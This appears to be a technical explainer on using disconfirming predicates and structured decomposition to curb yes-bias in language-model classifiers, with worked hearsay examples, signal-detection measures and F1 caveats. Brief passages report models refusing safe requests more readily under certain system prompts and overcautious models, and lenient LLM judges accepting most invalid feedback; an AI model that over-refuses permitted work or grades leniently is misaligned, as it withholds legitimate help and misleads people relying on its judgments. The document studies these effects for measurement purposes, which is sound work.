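# Do disconfirming predicates reduce confirmation bias in language-model classifiers, and does the benefit last as models improve?

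## How a language model classifies text, and what confirmation bias means there

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed categories, such as spam and not spam. A large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives, can do this from written instructions alone. When asked whether a text has some property, some models answer yes too readily, even for texts that lack it. One proposed remedy is to have the model also judge a disconfirming predicate, a statement that counts against the label, before it decides. The question is whether this remedy reduces this confirmation bias, and whether any benefit lasts as models improve.

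A model might be asked, for example, whether a statement is hearsay. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party introduces to prove the truth of what the statement asserts. Suppose a court must decide whether a driver had been warned about her car, and one side offers the fact that a mechanic told her "your brakes are failing". This is not hearsay, because the remark proves that she was warned whether or not the brakes were failing. A model that labels it hearsay is wrong, although the case resembles hearsay in that the mechanic spoke outside court and asserted a fact.

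### Classification by prompt

A prompt, the text a user gives the model, turns a general model into a classifier by fixing the question and the permitted answers. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave models the legal definition of hearsay and the facts, then asked "Is there hearsay?" and allowed only "Yes" or "No". In a variant, Braun asked "What is this statement?" and allowed only "Hearsay" or "Other Statement". Ordinary software then reads the reply and records it as the label. Models keep to the format well enough for this to work. Of roughly 153,000 yes-or-no replies that Braun processed, 99.4 percent consisted of the bare word.

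The same pattern works for more than two labels. In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026), a prompt for film reviews lists five grades of sentiment and includes an instruction to answer without reasoning. Another prompt in that paper contains an annotator's label, which the model must judge using only "True" or "False", so checking a label is also a classification task. Researchers call a prompt without solved examples zero-shot and one with a few solved examples few-shot.

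A single question such as "Is there hearsay?" combines several judgments. A designer can split them into predicates, which are statements about the text that the model judges true or false. *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2025) does this for hearsay. In one of its cases, the issue is whether Martin punched James, and the evidence is that Martin smiled and nodded when an officer at the scene asked him if he had. The predicates cover whether the nod is a statement, whether it happened out of court, whether it asserts something, and whether a party is using it to prove that assertion on the disputed issue. All of them are true here. In the mechanic's case, the predicate about proving the truth of the assertion is false, so a classifier that judged it correctly would not answer yes.

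Predicates of this kind are common outside law. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026), a model judges 17 of them for each hospital discharge note, including whether the patient lives alone and whether the patient has an active substance-use problem. The model can answer "yes", "no" or "not documented". For the substance-use predicate, "Patient denies alcohol use" counts as a "no", while a note that never mentions substance use gets "not documented". With only "yes" and "no" available, the model would have to choose one even when the note doesn't mention the subject, and a careless choice would cause errors that have little to do with how well the model reads.

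### Counting errors, and what they cost

A yes-or-no classifier can wrongly apply a label to a text (a false positive) or wrongly leave it off (a false negative). The invented counts below describe a classifier that has judged 100 pieces of evidence.

| | Classifier says yes | Classifier says no |
|---|---|---|
| 40 pieces that are hearsay | 36 true positives | 4 false negatives |
| 60 pieces that are not hearsay | 18 false positives | 42 true negatives |

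Precision is the share of positive labels that are right, here 36 of 54, or 0.67. Recall is the share of actual hearsay pieces that the classifier finds, here 36 of 40, or 0.90. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.77 here. The false positive rate is the share of non-hearsay pieces that the classifier labels as hearsay, here 18 of 60, or 0.30. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 0.78.

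The mix of cases affects these measures differently. Suppose only 10 of the 100 pieces were hearsay and the classifier kept the same recall and false positive rate. It would find 9 of the 10 and wrongly label 27 of the other 90, so precision would drop from 0.67 to 0.25. A precision score from a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to precision in a setting where the property is rare.

The harm a false positive does depends on who acts on the label. A lawyer who trusts a wrong "hearsay" label may drop evidence that the court would have admitted. In medicine, the label can become a diagnosis. *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (2026) describes a model that recorded hypertension for a patient because of one raised blood-pressure reading. Errors like that seem to be typical. For *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026), researchers manually reviewed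 104 apparent false positives from a biomedical labelling system. In 29.8 percent of them the model had stretched the passage into a broader claim, and in 26.9 percent it had inferred something that the passage did not support. Another 17.3 percent were correct labels that the human annotators had missed. The sample came from only 20 passages, but it shows that a count of false positives may include the annotators' mistakes as well as the model's.

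Overall accuracy can hide the problem almost completely when few items are invalid. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models judged whether feedback on students' faulty Python programs was valid. Most of the models accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback, but they also typically accepted more than 75 percent of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted every item would have been about 92.5 percent accurate. The lenient judges made the models that wrote the feedback look better than they were, which harmed people choosing between models.

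Language models also make the opposite error, failing to apply a label where it fits. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a benchmark of Bengali social media posts, they missed on average about 37 of the 46 posts that human annotators had marked as hateful. A moderator relying on such a classifier would see few false alarms but leave most of the hateful posts online. Any remedy that makes a model less likely to apply a label would make this classifier worse.

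### Four things that go by the name of confirmation bias

Psychologists and computer scientists use "confirmation bias" to mean several tendencies that can occur separately, and a remedy for one may not reduce another.

**Confirmation bias can mean seeking only tests that would confirm a guess.** The classic demonstration is a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. He told participants that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples and hearing whether each one fitted. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and proposes 8-10-12 will hear yes and learn very little, whereas 3-7-20 would expose the mistake. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6 of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right at their first announcement.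 Those six had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every triple that agreed with it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

Jhaveri and colleagues then gave a version of the game to eleven language models, counting a model with step-by-step reasoning switched on separately from the same model without it. Under the plain instructions, every model proposed more triples that agreed with its guess than contradicted it, and success ranged from 6 to 73 percent. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), another rule-discovery benchmark, likewise found that a high share of confirming tests strongly predicts failure. But confirming tests are not always a sign of bias in either benchmark. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge later work on Wason's task showing that if the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, a test that agrees with the guess can refute it. A better score also doesn't always mean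 less bias. When the researchers switched on reasoning in Qwen3-32B, its success rose from 33 to 41 percent, but its ratio of contradicting to agreeing tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 20 models discount contrary evidence after making a decision. Each model read a proposal and a list of arguments against it, then said how many of the arguments were relevant. The prompt presented the model as undecided on the proposal in one version and as having already decided in the other. A model shows the bias if it finds fewer arguments relevant in the second version. GPT-4o, then among the most capable models, averaged 0.00 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means no measurable bias of this kind.

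Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, use the term "input confirmation bias" for a model's tendency to follow the slant of the user's question. They took questions such as whether science has proved the flavouring MSG harmful in small doses, and rephrased them to favour one side. "What evidence supports the view that MSG is harmful" and "what evidence challenges the view" are about the same facts, yet the accuracy of the models' answers changed substantially with the phrasing. Du (2025), in *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots*, suggests that this happens because a language model produces the most plausible continuation of its prompt, which for a loaded question usually means accepting the premise. Du's article is conceptual and contains no measurements.

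In a language-model classifier, confirmation bias can mean asserting a property because the question asked about it. "Is there hearsay?" names one property and doesn't mention its opposite. The suspicion is that this alone makes the model more likely to answer yes, even though the question presupposes nothing and the model has the whole text, no earlier decision to defend and no experiments to choose. Sadowski and Chudziak describe this as models "preferentially extracting positive instances of predicates while neglecting their negation". On their account, a model that judges only whether a statement was made out of court will tend to find that it was. Their remedy is to make the model also judge the opposite predicate, that the statement was made in court.

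The two main trials of disconfirming predicates, which Sadowski and Chudziak published in 2025 and followed up on newer models in 2026, both concern this last tendency. The results from Wason's game, the "already decided" test and loaded questions are relevant to it only by analogy, because a model could look for refutations in a guessing game and still over-assert predicates when classifying a contract.

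### Do models really lean towards yes?

In their 2025 paper, Sadowski and Chudziak treat confirmation bias as a known fact about language models and do not measure it separately. Other researchers have come close to measuring it, and their results are more mixed than the paper suggests.

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about stories in several languages, comes closest to directly measuring the tendency that worries Sadowski and Chudziak. It separates models' preference for the proposition containing the term named in the question from their preference for the word "yes" or "no". Under plain questions, every model favoured the named term in every language tested, by an average of 0.08. The models also favoured the word "no", by an average of 0.11. So the tendency seems to exist, but it is small, and a preference for "no" can cancel it.

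Braun's experiment is also evidence against a general bias toward yes. On seven English tasks drawn from legal texts, he compared prompts that offered two named answers with prompts that asked for yes or no. All five models gave more negative answers to the yes-or-no prompts, by between 31 and 203 percent. The two-answer prompts listed the property in question first, and some models picked it almost every time, so part of the increase may come from removing that tendency. On the hearsay task, false positives fell in four of the five models. In GPT-4o they rose from 4 to 8 among the 53 cases that were not hearsay, but it also correctly identified more of the 41 hearsay cases, 31 instead of 24. These numbers are small, but they come from a model that showed no bias in the "already decided" test.

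More recent work also finds that the direction of the bias varies. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly to yes and others strongly to no. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) explains that a single yes is hard to interpret because it combines the model's verdict on the proposition, a bias toward the word itself, and an effect of the word's position among the printed options. Across ten frontier models and 1.35 million trials on moral dilemmas, biases tied to the form of the answer were widespread, but different models had different kinds. Anyone trying to correct a classifier's bias toward yes should therefore first check that the model has that bias on the task in question.

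### The two claims under examination

The case for disconfirming predicates rests on two claims. The first is that a model makes fewer false positives when it has to weigh disconfirming factors, and the second is that this happens because its confirmation bias has shrunk. The 2025 trial reported gains for some models on one legal task, while the 2026 trial found that the method lowered overall performance. Even a clear fall in false positives would establish only the first claim.

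One of Braun's comparisons shows how much the two can differ. The task was to say whether a contract clause caps a party's liability, and half of the 1,246 clauses did. When the permitted answers were "Cap" and "Uncapped", the model Mistral-Small-24B answered "Cap" every time, a false positive rate of 100 percent. With the yes-or-no wording, it wrongly said yes to only 8 of the 623 clauses without a cap. The change of wording nearly eliminated false positives without adding a disconfirming predicate or anything else for the model to weigh. But the model now missed 398 of the 623 real caps, so recall fell from 100 percent to 36. For the second claim to hold, a disconfirming predicate has to remove the wrong yeses and keep most of the right ones.

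## Writing the disconfirming predicates and the rule that uses them

The wording of a disconfirming predicate and the way the classifier uses the answer both affect whether the predicate removes wrong yeses and keeps the right ones. Sadowski and Chudziak include disconfirming predicates in a three-step method called structured decomposition. The model first finds the entities that a definition refers to, then judges predicates about them. Finally, a separate program, the reasoner, applies a written rule to the model's answers.

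### From Martin's nod to a label

In Martin's case, the model first identifies three entities: the disputed issue *l* (whether Martin punched James), the statement *s* (his smile and nod when the officer asked him) and the assertion *a* that the statement conveys (that he punched James). It then judges five predicates and gives a reason for each answer.

| Predicate | What it states | The model's reason for judging it true |
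|---|---|---|
| IsStatement(s) | s is communication intended to assert something | Martin smiled and nodded on purpose, in reply to a direct question |
| IsOutOfCourt(s) | The speaker made s outside court | He did so at the scene, to an officer |
| HasAssertion(s, a) | s conveys the claim a | The nod conveyed that he had punched James |
| IntroducedFor(s, l) | A party offers s to help settle l | The nod bears on the disputed matter |
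| ProvesTruth(s, l) | A party offers s to prove what s asserts | The party wants to show that he did it, not to reveal his state of mind |

The rule combines them:

IsHearsay(s, l) ↔ IsStatement(s) ∧ IsOutOfCourt(s) ∧ ∃a [HasAssertion(s, a) ∧ IntroducedFor(s, l) ∧ ProvesTruth(s, l)]

Here ↔ means "exactly when", ∧ means "and", and ∃a means "there is some assertion a such that". A rule of this form joins its predicates with "and", so a single false answer blocks the label. All five predicates are true of Martin's nod, so the reasoner returns "hearsay".

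The reasoner always applies the rule correctly, but it cannot fix a wrong answer from the model. If the rule is sound and the classifier still labels something hearsay that isn't, the model must have picked the wrong entities or marked a false predicate as true. The recorded answers show where the mistake happened, which helps in deciding what to add.

Sadowski and Chudziak added the opposite predicate, IsInCourt(s), to counter confirmation bias. The correct value of IsInCourt(s) for Martin's nod is "false". They warned that every extra predicate makes the prompt more complex, and said designers should test whether pairing a predicate with its opposite helps.

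### Why the authors asked for an explicit negative

In their follow-up, *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) gave a second reason for the pairs, based on how the software works. They had rewritten the rule for OWL, a standard format for recording definitions and facts. Programs that reason over OWL make the open-world assumption: a fact that nobody has recorded is unknown, not false. If a staff directory lists no phone number for Anna, a program that makes the opposite, closed-world assumption concludes that she has no phone, while an OWL reasoner concludes nothing. Likewise, the reasoner can't infer that a statement was made in court just because there is no record that it was made elsewhere. Asking the model about IsInCourt gives the reasoner a recorded answer to use.

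This reason carries little weight for the hearsay rule. The authors come close to saying so when they point out that a conjunction fails in the same way whether a missing condition counts as unknown or as false. An explicit "in court" predicate would matter only to a rule that used it, and neither paper prints such a rule. The hearsay rule in both papers includes the out-of-court condition but no in-court one.

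The 2026 paper describes the version with pairs as identical to the one without, except for the extra predicates the model must judge. It names one pair for each of its three tasks, and the hearsay pair is IsOutOfCourt with IsInCourt. The 2025 paper gives that pair only as an example and lists no others. Both papers point to public code for the full prompts, but neither describes a reasoner that uses the model's answer for the disconfirming predicate. Under the printed rule, the reasoner would ignore a judgment that IsInCourt is true.

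### Four ways to use the added answer

A designer can ask the model about a disconfirming predicate but leave the answer out of the rule. Both trials apparently did this whenever a reasoner made the decision. The added predicate can then change the label only by changing the model's other answers. Asking whether someone was testifying may lead the model to judge IsOutOfCourt more carefully. It may also make the model more hesitant about every predicate, or the model may handle the longer list of questions less well. The reasoner receives only the resulting answers, so a reader can't tell from the label alone which of these happened.

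The designer can give the answer a direct effect by adding a veto to the rule. The veto is one extra condition, ¬IsInCourt(s), where ¬ means "not". The table shows what each rule does when the other four conditions hold.

| IsOutOfCourt | IsInCourt | Added answer left out of the rule | Added answer used as a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | Hearsay | Hearsay |
| True | True | Hearsay | Not hearsay |
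| False | True | Not hearsay | Not hearsay |
| False | False | Not hearsay | Not hearsay |

The two rules differ only when the model judges both predicates true. If a model always gives opposite answers to the pair, the veto changes nothing, even when both answers are wrong. The error rates of the two answers determine whether most of the labels the veto blocks are mistakes.

The open-world assumption matters for a veto. SWRL, the rule language that Sadowski and Chudziak used, builds its conditions from recorded facts, so the program would have to record "not in court" as a separate fact. If the model skipped the question of whether the statement was made in court, that fact would be missing and the rule could not return "hearsay". Ordinary code that treats a missing answer as false would not block the label. A designer should decide in advance whether a missing answer blocks the label.

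The model can also weigh all the answers itself. Sadowski and Chudziak tested this variant, which they call SD-Direct, in both trials. In 2025 the model did everything in a single call (one request and one reply). In 2026 it judged the predicates first and chose the label in an additional call. Sadowski and Chudziak concluded from two of their three tasks that the extra judgment introduced new errors, although in principle a model that sees all the answers together could notice a clash and resolve it sensibly. This variant also doesn't guarantee that the same answers always produce the same label.

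With enough labelled examples, a designer can instead estimate how much each answer should count. Pospisil (2026), in *LLM Classification Is Feature Engineering*, recommends feeding a model's answers into logistic regression, a standard statistical method that turns a weighted sum into a probability. For the hearsay pair it would look like this:

p(hearsay) = σ(α + β₁·Out + β₂·In + …)

Out and In each equal 1 if the model classifies the predicate as true and 0 if false. The function σ converts the sum into a probability, and the labelled examples determine α and the weights. A useful disconfirming predicate gets a negative weight. A veto is the extreme case, in which β₂ is so negative that no other answer can outweigh it.

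If the model always answers a pair of exact opposites consistently, In equals 1 − Out, and the sum in the formula becomes (α + β₂) + (β₁ − β₂)·Out, which is a regression on IsOutOfCourt alone. The second answer therefore adds information only when the model's two answers are not opposites.

Pospisil demonstrates the approach on 4,618 tweets that experts had labelled as ironic or not. The model identified 96.5 percent of the ironic tweets but also labelled too many others ironic. The regression estimated the probability of irony at 0.69 for tweets the model labelled ironic and 0.19 for the rest. Because the regression's only input was one yes-or-no answer, it corrected the probabilities without changing the order of the tweets, so F1 stayed at 0.747. Answers to further questions would separate the tweets more finely and let the designer choose a threshold. The regression requires labelled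 data, but anyone who wants to measure the classifier already needs some.

### Bare negations and specific defeaters

IsInCourt is a bare negation, because it only reverses a condition that the rule already contains. A defeater describes a particular situation in which the label would be wrong. In one of the hearsay cases, a party tries to prove that Arthur knew English by offering the fact that he told Bill, in English, that he thought Mary had robbed the bank. This isn't hearsay, because Arthur's words show that he knew English whether or not Mary robbed the bank. But he spoke out of court, so the correct answer to IsInCourt is "false", and a veto based on it wouldn't block the hearsay label. A defeater that fits this case would be "the party offers the words to show that the speaker knew English, not that the words were true".

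Arthur's case is typical of the test set. The hearsay cases in both trials come from *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for language models. Of the 53 test cases that are not hearsay, 14 concern statements made in court, 19 concern conduct not intended as an assertion, and 20 concern statements that a party offers for a purpose other than proving their truth. Even a flawless veto on IsInCourt could correct false positives only among the 14 in-court cases.

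One rule in the 2026 trial already contains something close to a defeater. The task is to decide whether a scientific abstract describes a computational method being applied to a problem. Abstracts often mention a method and a problem together for other reasons, such as comparing two methods. Sadowski and Chudziak therefore wrote a condition, NotExclRelation, that is true only if the text does more than compare the two, list them side by side, or describe one as a part, feature or type of the other. The rule includes this condition with or without the complementary pair, so on this task the trial tested the effect of adding a bare negation to a rule that already had something like a defeater.

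Disconfirming predicates need careful wording, because one that is too broad blocks correct labels. In *Trace2Policy*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three models written rules for the same hearsay task and let the models make the decision. The rules included four patterns that are not hearsay: in-court testimony, words that matter as an act, words that matter for their effect on the listener, and conduct that asserts nothing.

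With these rules, the models made most of their mistakes on ordinary hearsay. They tended to treat any statement about the speaker's state of mind or knowledge as "not offered for its truth", and therefore as not hearsay. When the researchers narrowed that defeater, the models caught more ordinary hearsay but mislabelled many cases in which the defeater did apply. A second revision distinguished a statement that matters because someone made it from one that matters because of what it reports. The table gives the number of correct answers with the original rules, the narrower defeater and the second revision.

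| Model | Ordinary hearsay (19 cases) | Statements not offered for their truth (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 → 18 → 16 | 13 → 7 → 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 → 18 → 17 | 13 → 8 → 14 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11 → 18 → 18 | 11 → 4 → 12 |

Average accuracy over all 64 test cases rose from 83.9 percent with the original rules to 92.2 percent with the final ones. This probably overstates the improvement, because Zha and colleagues used some errors from these same cases to revise the rules. The change in the middle column of results is still informative, because all three models moved in the same direction when the defeater became narrower, making fewer errors of one kind and more of the other.

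A designer should therefore aim the predicate at the condition that causes the errors. To find it, the designer can run the classifier on labelled cases without any disconfirming predicate, collect the false positives, and check which condition the model wrongly judged true in each. If most of the errors come from ProvesTruth, another question about the courtroom is unlikely to help much. The new predicate should describe the situation that the model keeps misreading, in terms general enough to cover cases outside the sample. The designer should then test it on different cases, counting both the false positives it removes and the hearsay it causes the classifier to miss.

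### Order, calls and the place of definitions

A language model writes its reply in order, so each answer can depend on earlier text but not on later text. If IsOutOfCourt comes first and the model writes "true", the most natural continuation for IsInCourt is "false", and the second question adds little. If the disconfirming predicate comes first, its answer can affect the judgment that follows, but it could also push the model towards "no" in all cases. Neither of the two main trials compared different orders, so the effect of order still needs to be tested.

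Whether to use one call or several depends on how the designer plans to use the disconfirming predicate's answer. If the rule leaves that answer out, it can affect the classification only by sharing a call with the other predicates or coming before them in the conversation. Separate calls have an advantage for a veto or fitted weights, because the model can't simply write the opposite of its previous answer. However, they cost more, and the same model may still misread the text in the same way both times.

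Classifiers of this kind usually answer by filling in a schema, a template of named fields. Each field can have a description, so a predicate's definition can go there or in the prompt. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, tested whether the placement matters. Models sorted 48 short workplace messages into four kinds of argument, such as a conclusion followed by a reason. Lin gave the kinds nonsense names like "tomil" and "varek" so that models had to rely on the definitions. Lin then moved the same definitions between the schema, the user's prompt and the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions.

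In eight of ten model configurations, the definitions worked about equally well in the schema and in the system prompt. The other two, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 without reasoning, were 12.5 and 11.25 percentage points more accurate with the definitions in the system prompt, a difference of five or six messages out of 48.

Conflicting definitions hurt accuracy more. When the system prompt held the right definitions and the schema had them swapped, accuracy fell from 52.5 to 7 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 100 to 73 percent for GPT-5.5 without reasoning, while GPT-5.4 did not get worse. Swapping every definition is an extreme case, but a milder conflict could easily arise if someone revised IsOutOfCourt in the prompt and forgot to update the copy in the schema. Lin recommends keeping each definition in one place, by default the system prompt.

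Adding a free-text reasoning field before the label helped more than moving the definitions did. In the five configurations that Lin reports as having room to improve, it raised accuracy by 15 to 24 points. GPT-4.1 went from 77 to 98 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 17.5 points even with its built-in reasoning switched on. Models already close to 100 percent had almost no room to improve.

Lin's task had only one label to fill in, whereas the hearsay schema has five or six predicates. In further experiments with many fields, Lin found no reliable effect of where the definitions went, and the gain from a reasoning field may not carry over to such schemas either. Having the model write a short reason before each true or false is still sensible, since a reason written afterwards can't change the answer. The version without the disconfirming predicate should have the same reasoning fields.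 Otherwise, an improvement might come from the extra reasoning rather than the predicate.

### When both answers are true, or both false

Models contradict themselves on opposed questions. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on plain and negated versions of the same questions, using texts from law, finance and medicine that included 94 hearsay cases. In its illustrative example, a query about suing a company, a model answers yes both to "Is this a courts question?" and to "This is not a courts question, correct?" The models got 52 to 61 percent of the individual yes-or-no questions right, and none of them answered every version correctly for even one text. The test was severe, with more than 50 versions per text, many of them leading, and no space for reasoning. The models were also fairly small, at 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, so stronger ones may be more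 consistent. Still, a designer can't assume that adding "not" to a predicate will reverse the answer. "The witness said this while testifying at the current trial" is safer wording than "the statement was not out of court".

Sometimes the definitions cause the contradiction. Sadowski and Chudziak define an out-of-court statement as one made outside the current trial or hearing. Testimony from an earlier trial meets that definition, although the witness gave it in a courtroom. If IsInCourt is defined only as "made in court", a model that applies both definitions correctly will judge both predicates true. Both definitions in a pair need to use the same boundary, which here is the current trial or hearing.

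If the definitions are sound and the model still answers true to both predicates, at least one answer is wrong, and the program cannot determine which. A veto returns no in these cases, which makes sense if a false positive is worse than a miss. Otherwise, the program can query the model again in a fresh call, with room for reasoning, or pass the case to a person. These contradictions are worth counting before adopting a veto on a bare negation, because they are the only cases in which the veto can change the original rule's result.

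Both predicates in a pair can correctly be false. The medical task in the 2026 trial is to decide whether a claim about who may join a clinical trial follows from that trial's entry criteria, using the pair FollowsFromPremise and StatementConflictsWithPremise. One claim is just "xiap gene mutation". The criteria contain nothing about this mutation, so the claim neither follows from them nor conflicts with them. A program that treated every claim that doesn't conflict as one that follows would get this case wrong. In the courtroom pair, both predicates may be false because the text doesn't show where the person spoke, or because nobody made a statement.

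A program can record inconclusive results instead of forcing them into yes or no. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) describes a method in which a model judges separately whether it can verify a claim and whether it can refute it, and the program stores the two answers as a pair. For a claim about who discovered America, both answers were false because accounts of the discovery differ. A classifier that uses this method can return "undecided" in such a case, and a person can then check whether the text lacks the relevant information or the model missed it.

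## Measuring whether bias fell or the classifier only became stricter

A model can produce fewer false positives without becoming less biased. If a designer adds "If in doubt, answer no" to the hearsay prompt, a model that follows the instruction will answer yes less often. It will wrongly label fewer pieces of evidence as hearsay, but it will also miss more real hearsay. A disconfirming predicate might have the same effect. In the 2025 trial, Sadowski and Chudziak saw precision rise and recall fall in some smaller models when they added the opposed predicates, which is the pattern a stricter threshold would produce.

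### Separating discrimination from threshold

Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of human perception, separates the two explanations. It treats each text as giving the classifier some amount of evidence for the label. Hearsay gives more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the classifier says yes whenever the evidence passes its threshold. Two rates, recall (H) and the false positive rate (F), are enough to estimate both quantities:

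d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The function z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a rate into a distance from the centre of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. The measure d′ is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread. It is 0 for a classifier that can't tell the groups apart. The criterion c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the groups. It is negative for a classifier that says yes readily and positive for a strict one.

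The first row below repeats the invented counts used earlier, with 40 pieces of hearsay and 60 other pieces.

| Classifier | Hearsay found | False positives | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Only stricter | 28 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Better at telling them apart | 36 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0.00 |

The stricter classifier makes a third as many false positives as the original. Its precision (0.82 against 0.67) and accuracy (0.82 against 0.78) are higher, but its d′ is the same, and it misses eight more pieces of hearsay. The classifier in the last row avoids the same 12 false positives without missing any more hearsay, so its d′ rises. Its c also rises, although recall hasn't changed, because the midpoint moves when the groups move apart. A higher c is therefore hard to interpret without d′.

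Real prompts can produce results close to the middle row, with the threshold moving in either direction. Braun's hearsay counts for GPT-4o give a d′ of 1.59 with the two named answers and 1.68 with yes or no. The threshold, c, fell from 0.59 to 0.17, which accounts for nearly all of the change.

A shift in threshold may be the usual effect of changing a prompt. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested how well 13 models refused unsafe requests while answering safe ones under eight types of system prompt. The type of prompt accounted for 29 percent of the otherwise unexplained variation in threshold (c) and 8 percent of that in discriminability (d′). All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under those that stressed answering. Refusing a request isn't the same task as labelling a text,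 and the three proprietary models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each. But a disconfirming predicate also adds text to a prompt, so a shift in threshold is the first explanation to rule out.

A classifier's accuracy can improve even if it only became stricter or more lenient. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, trained four overcautious models to say yes more readily when asked whether an action was wise. Accuracy rose by one to five percentage points, but the models' ability to tell wise actions from unwise ones did not change significantly. On other tests, where a model already said yes too readily, the same training tended to lower accuracy.

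What c measures is usually called "response bias", which is easy to confuse with confirmation bias. If confirmation bias pushes the model equally towards yes on every text, removing it will change only c, just as the instruction "If in doubt, answer no" would. If it makes the model overlook particular facts, such as that the speaker was on the witness stand, removing it should raise d′. A rise in d′ is therefore evidence that the model is judging the texts better, but a change in c alone could come from either less confirmation bias or a stricter classifier.

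### Rates of 0 and 1, and unequal spreads

The formulas break down when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds half a case to each count of yes answers and one case to each total:

H = (true positives + ½) / (actual positives + 1)

F = (false positives + ½) / (actual negatives + 1)

Dong and colleagues apply this correction to every rate, not only the extreme ones, so that all conditions get the same treatment. In the table above, it would lower each d′ by less than 0.1. It has a larger effect in small samples. No false positives in 100 negatives gives a z(F) of −2.58, but none in 10 gives −1.69, so d′ is lower in the smaller sample at the same hit rate. Two versions of a classifier should therefore be tested on the same cases.

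If a model gives every clause the same answer, the correction can't show whether it can tell the clauses apart. Mistral-Small-24B answered "Cap" for every clause in Braun's liability task, which gives a d′ of 0 and a c of about −3.2. With the yes-or-no wording, d′ was 1.85 and c was 1.28. The increase in d′ doesn't establish that the new wording made the model better at recognising caps, because it may already have been able to recognise them.

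The formula for d′ also assumes that the evidence is equally spread out in both groups. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this assumption on three small models answering factual questions, using the probability a model gave its answer as the evidence. The evidence varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones. The ratio of the spread for wrong answers to the spread for correct ones, estimated from the slope of a line through the z-scores at several thresholds, was between 0.52 and 0.84, whereas equal spreads would give 1.

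If hearsay evidence behaved like that, a stricter threshold alone could raise d′. With a ratio of 0.6, tightening the threshold of the original classifier in the table until F falls from 0.30 to 0.10 would lower H only to 0.80. The calculated d′ would rise from 1.81 to 2.11 although the model's evidence was the same. Nobody knows whether the ratio for hearsay is close to 0.6, so a gain of 0.2 or 0.3 in d′ that comes with a large change in c is weak evidence of better discrimination. Measures that allow for unequal spreads require results at several thresholds, and a classifier that returns only a label gives results at just one.

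### Why F1 can favour the wrong classifier

Researchers often report F1 instead, and Sadowski and Chudziak presented their main 2025 result that way. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are true positives, false positives and false negatives. True negatives aren't in the formula, so their number can change by any amount without affecting the score, as *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) points out. A classifier with 36 true positives, 18 false positives and 4 false negatives has an F1 of 0.77 whether the test set had 18 negatives, all misclassified, or 1,800, with 99 percent classified correctly.

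Because F1 includes precision, it also depends on how common the label is. When 40 percent of the evidence is hearsay, the original and stricter classifiers have nearly equal scores, 0.77 and 0.76. If only 10 percent is hearsay and each classifier's H and F stay the same, the scores become 0.39 and 0.54. The stricter classifier then looks much better, although both still have a d′ of 1.81. If a trial reports only F1, a method might appear to help on one test set and do nothing on another when the only difference is the mix of cases.

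When positives are common, F1 tends to favour positive answers. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a classifier with no information gets its best expected F1 by labelling everything positive. They also showed that if a classifier produces accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the best achievable F1, so it never exceeds 0.5. In Braun's liability task, answering "Cap" every time gives an F1 of 0.67, while the yes-or-no wording gives 0.53 even though it did separate the clauses. A fall in F1 therefore doesn't prove that a method has made a model worse at telling cases apart.

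When positives are rare, F1 can favour a stricter classifier even if it is worse at telling positives from negatives. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compared two classifiers that looked for safety violations in 1,000 items, 8.3 percent of which were violations. One had a recall of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.15. The stricter one had a recall of 0.57 and a false positive rate of 0.08. The stricter classifier had a slightly higher F1, 0.47 against 0.45, but a lower d′, which measures how well a classifier separates the two classes, 1.61 against 1.76.

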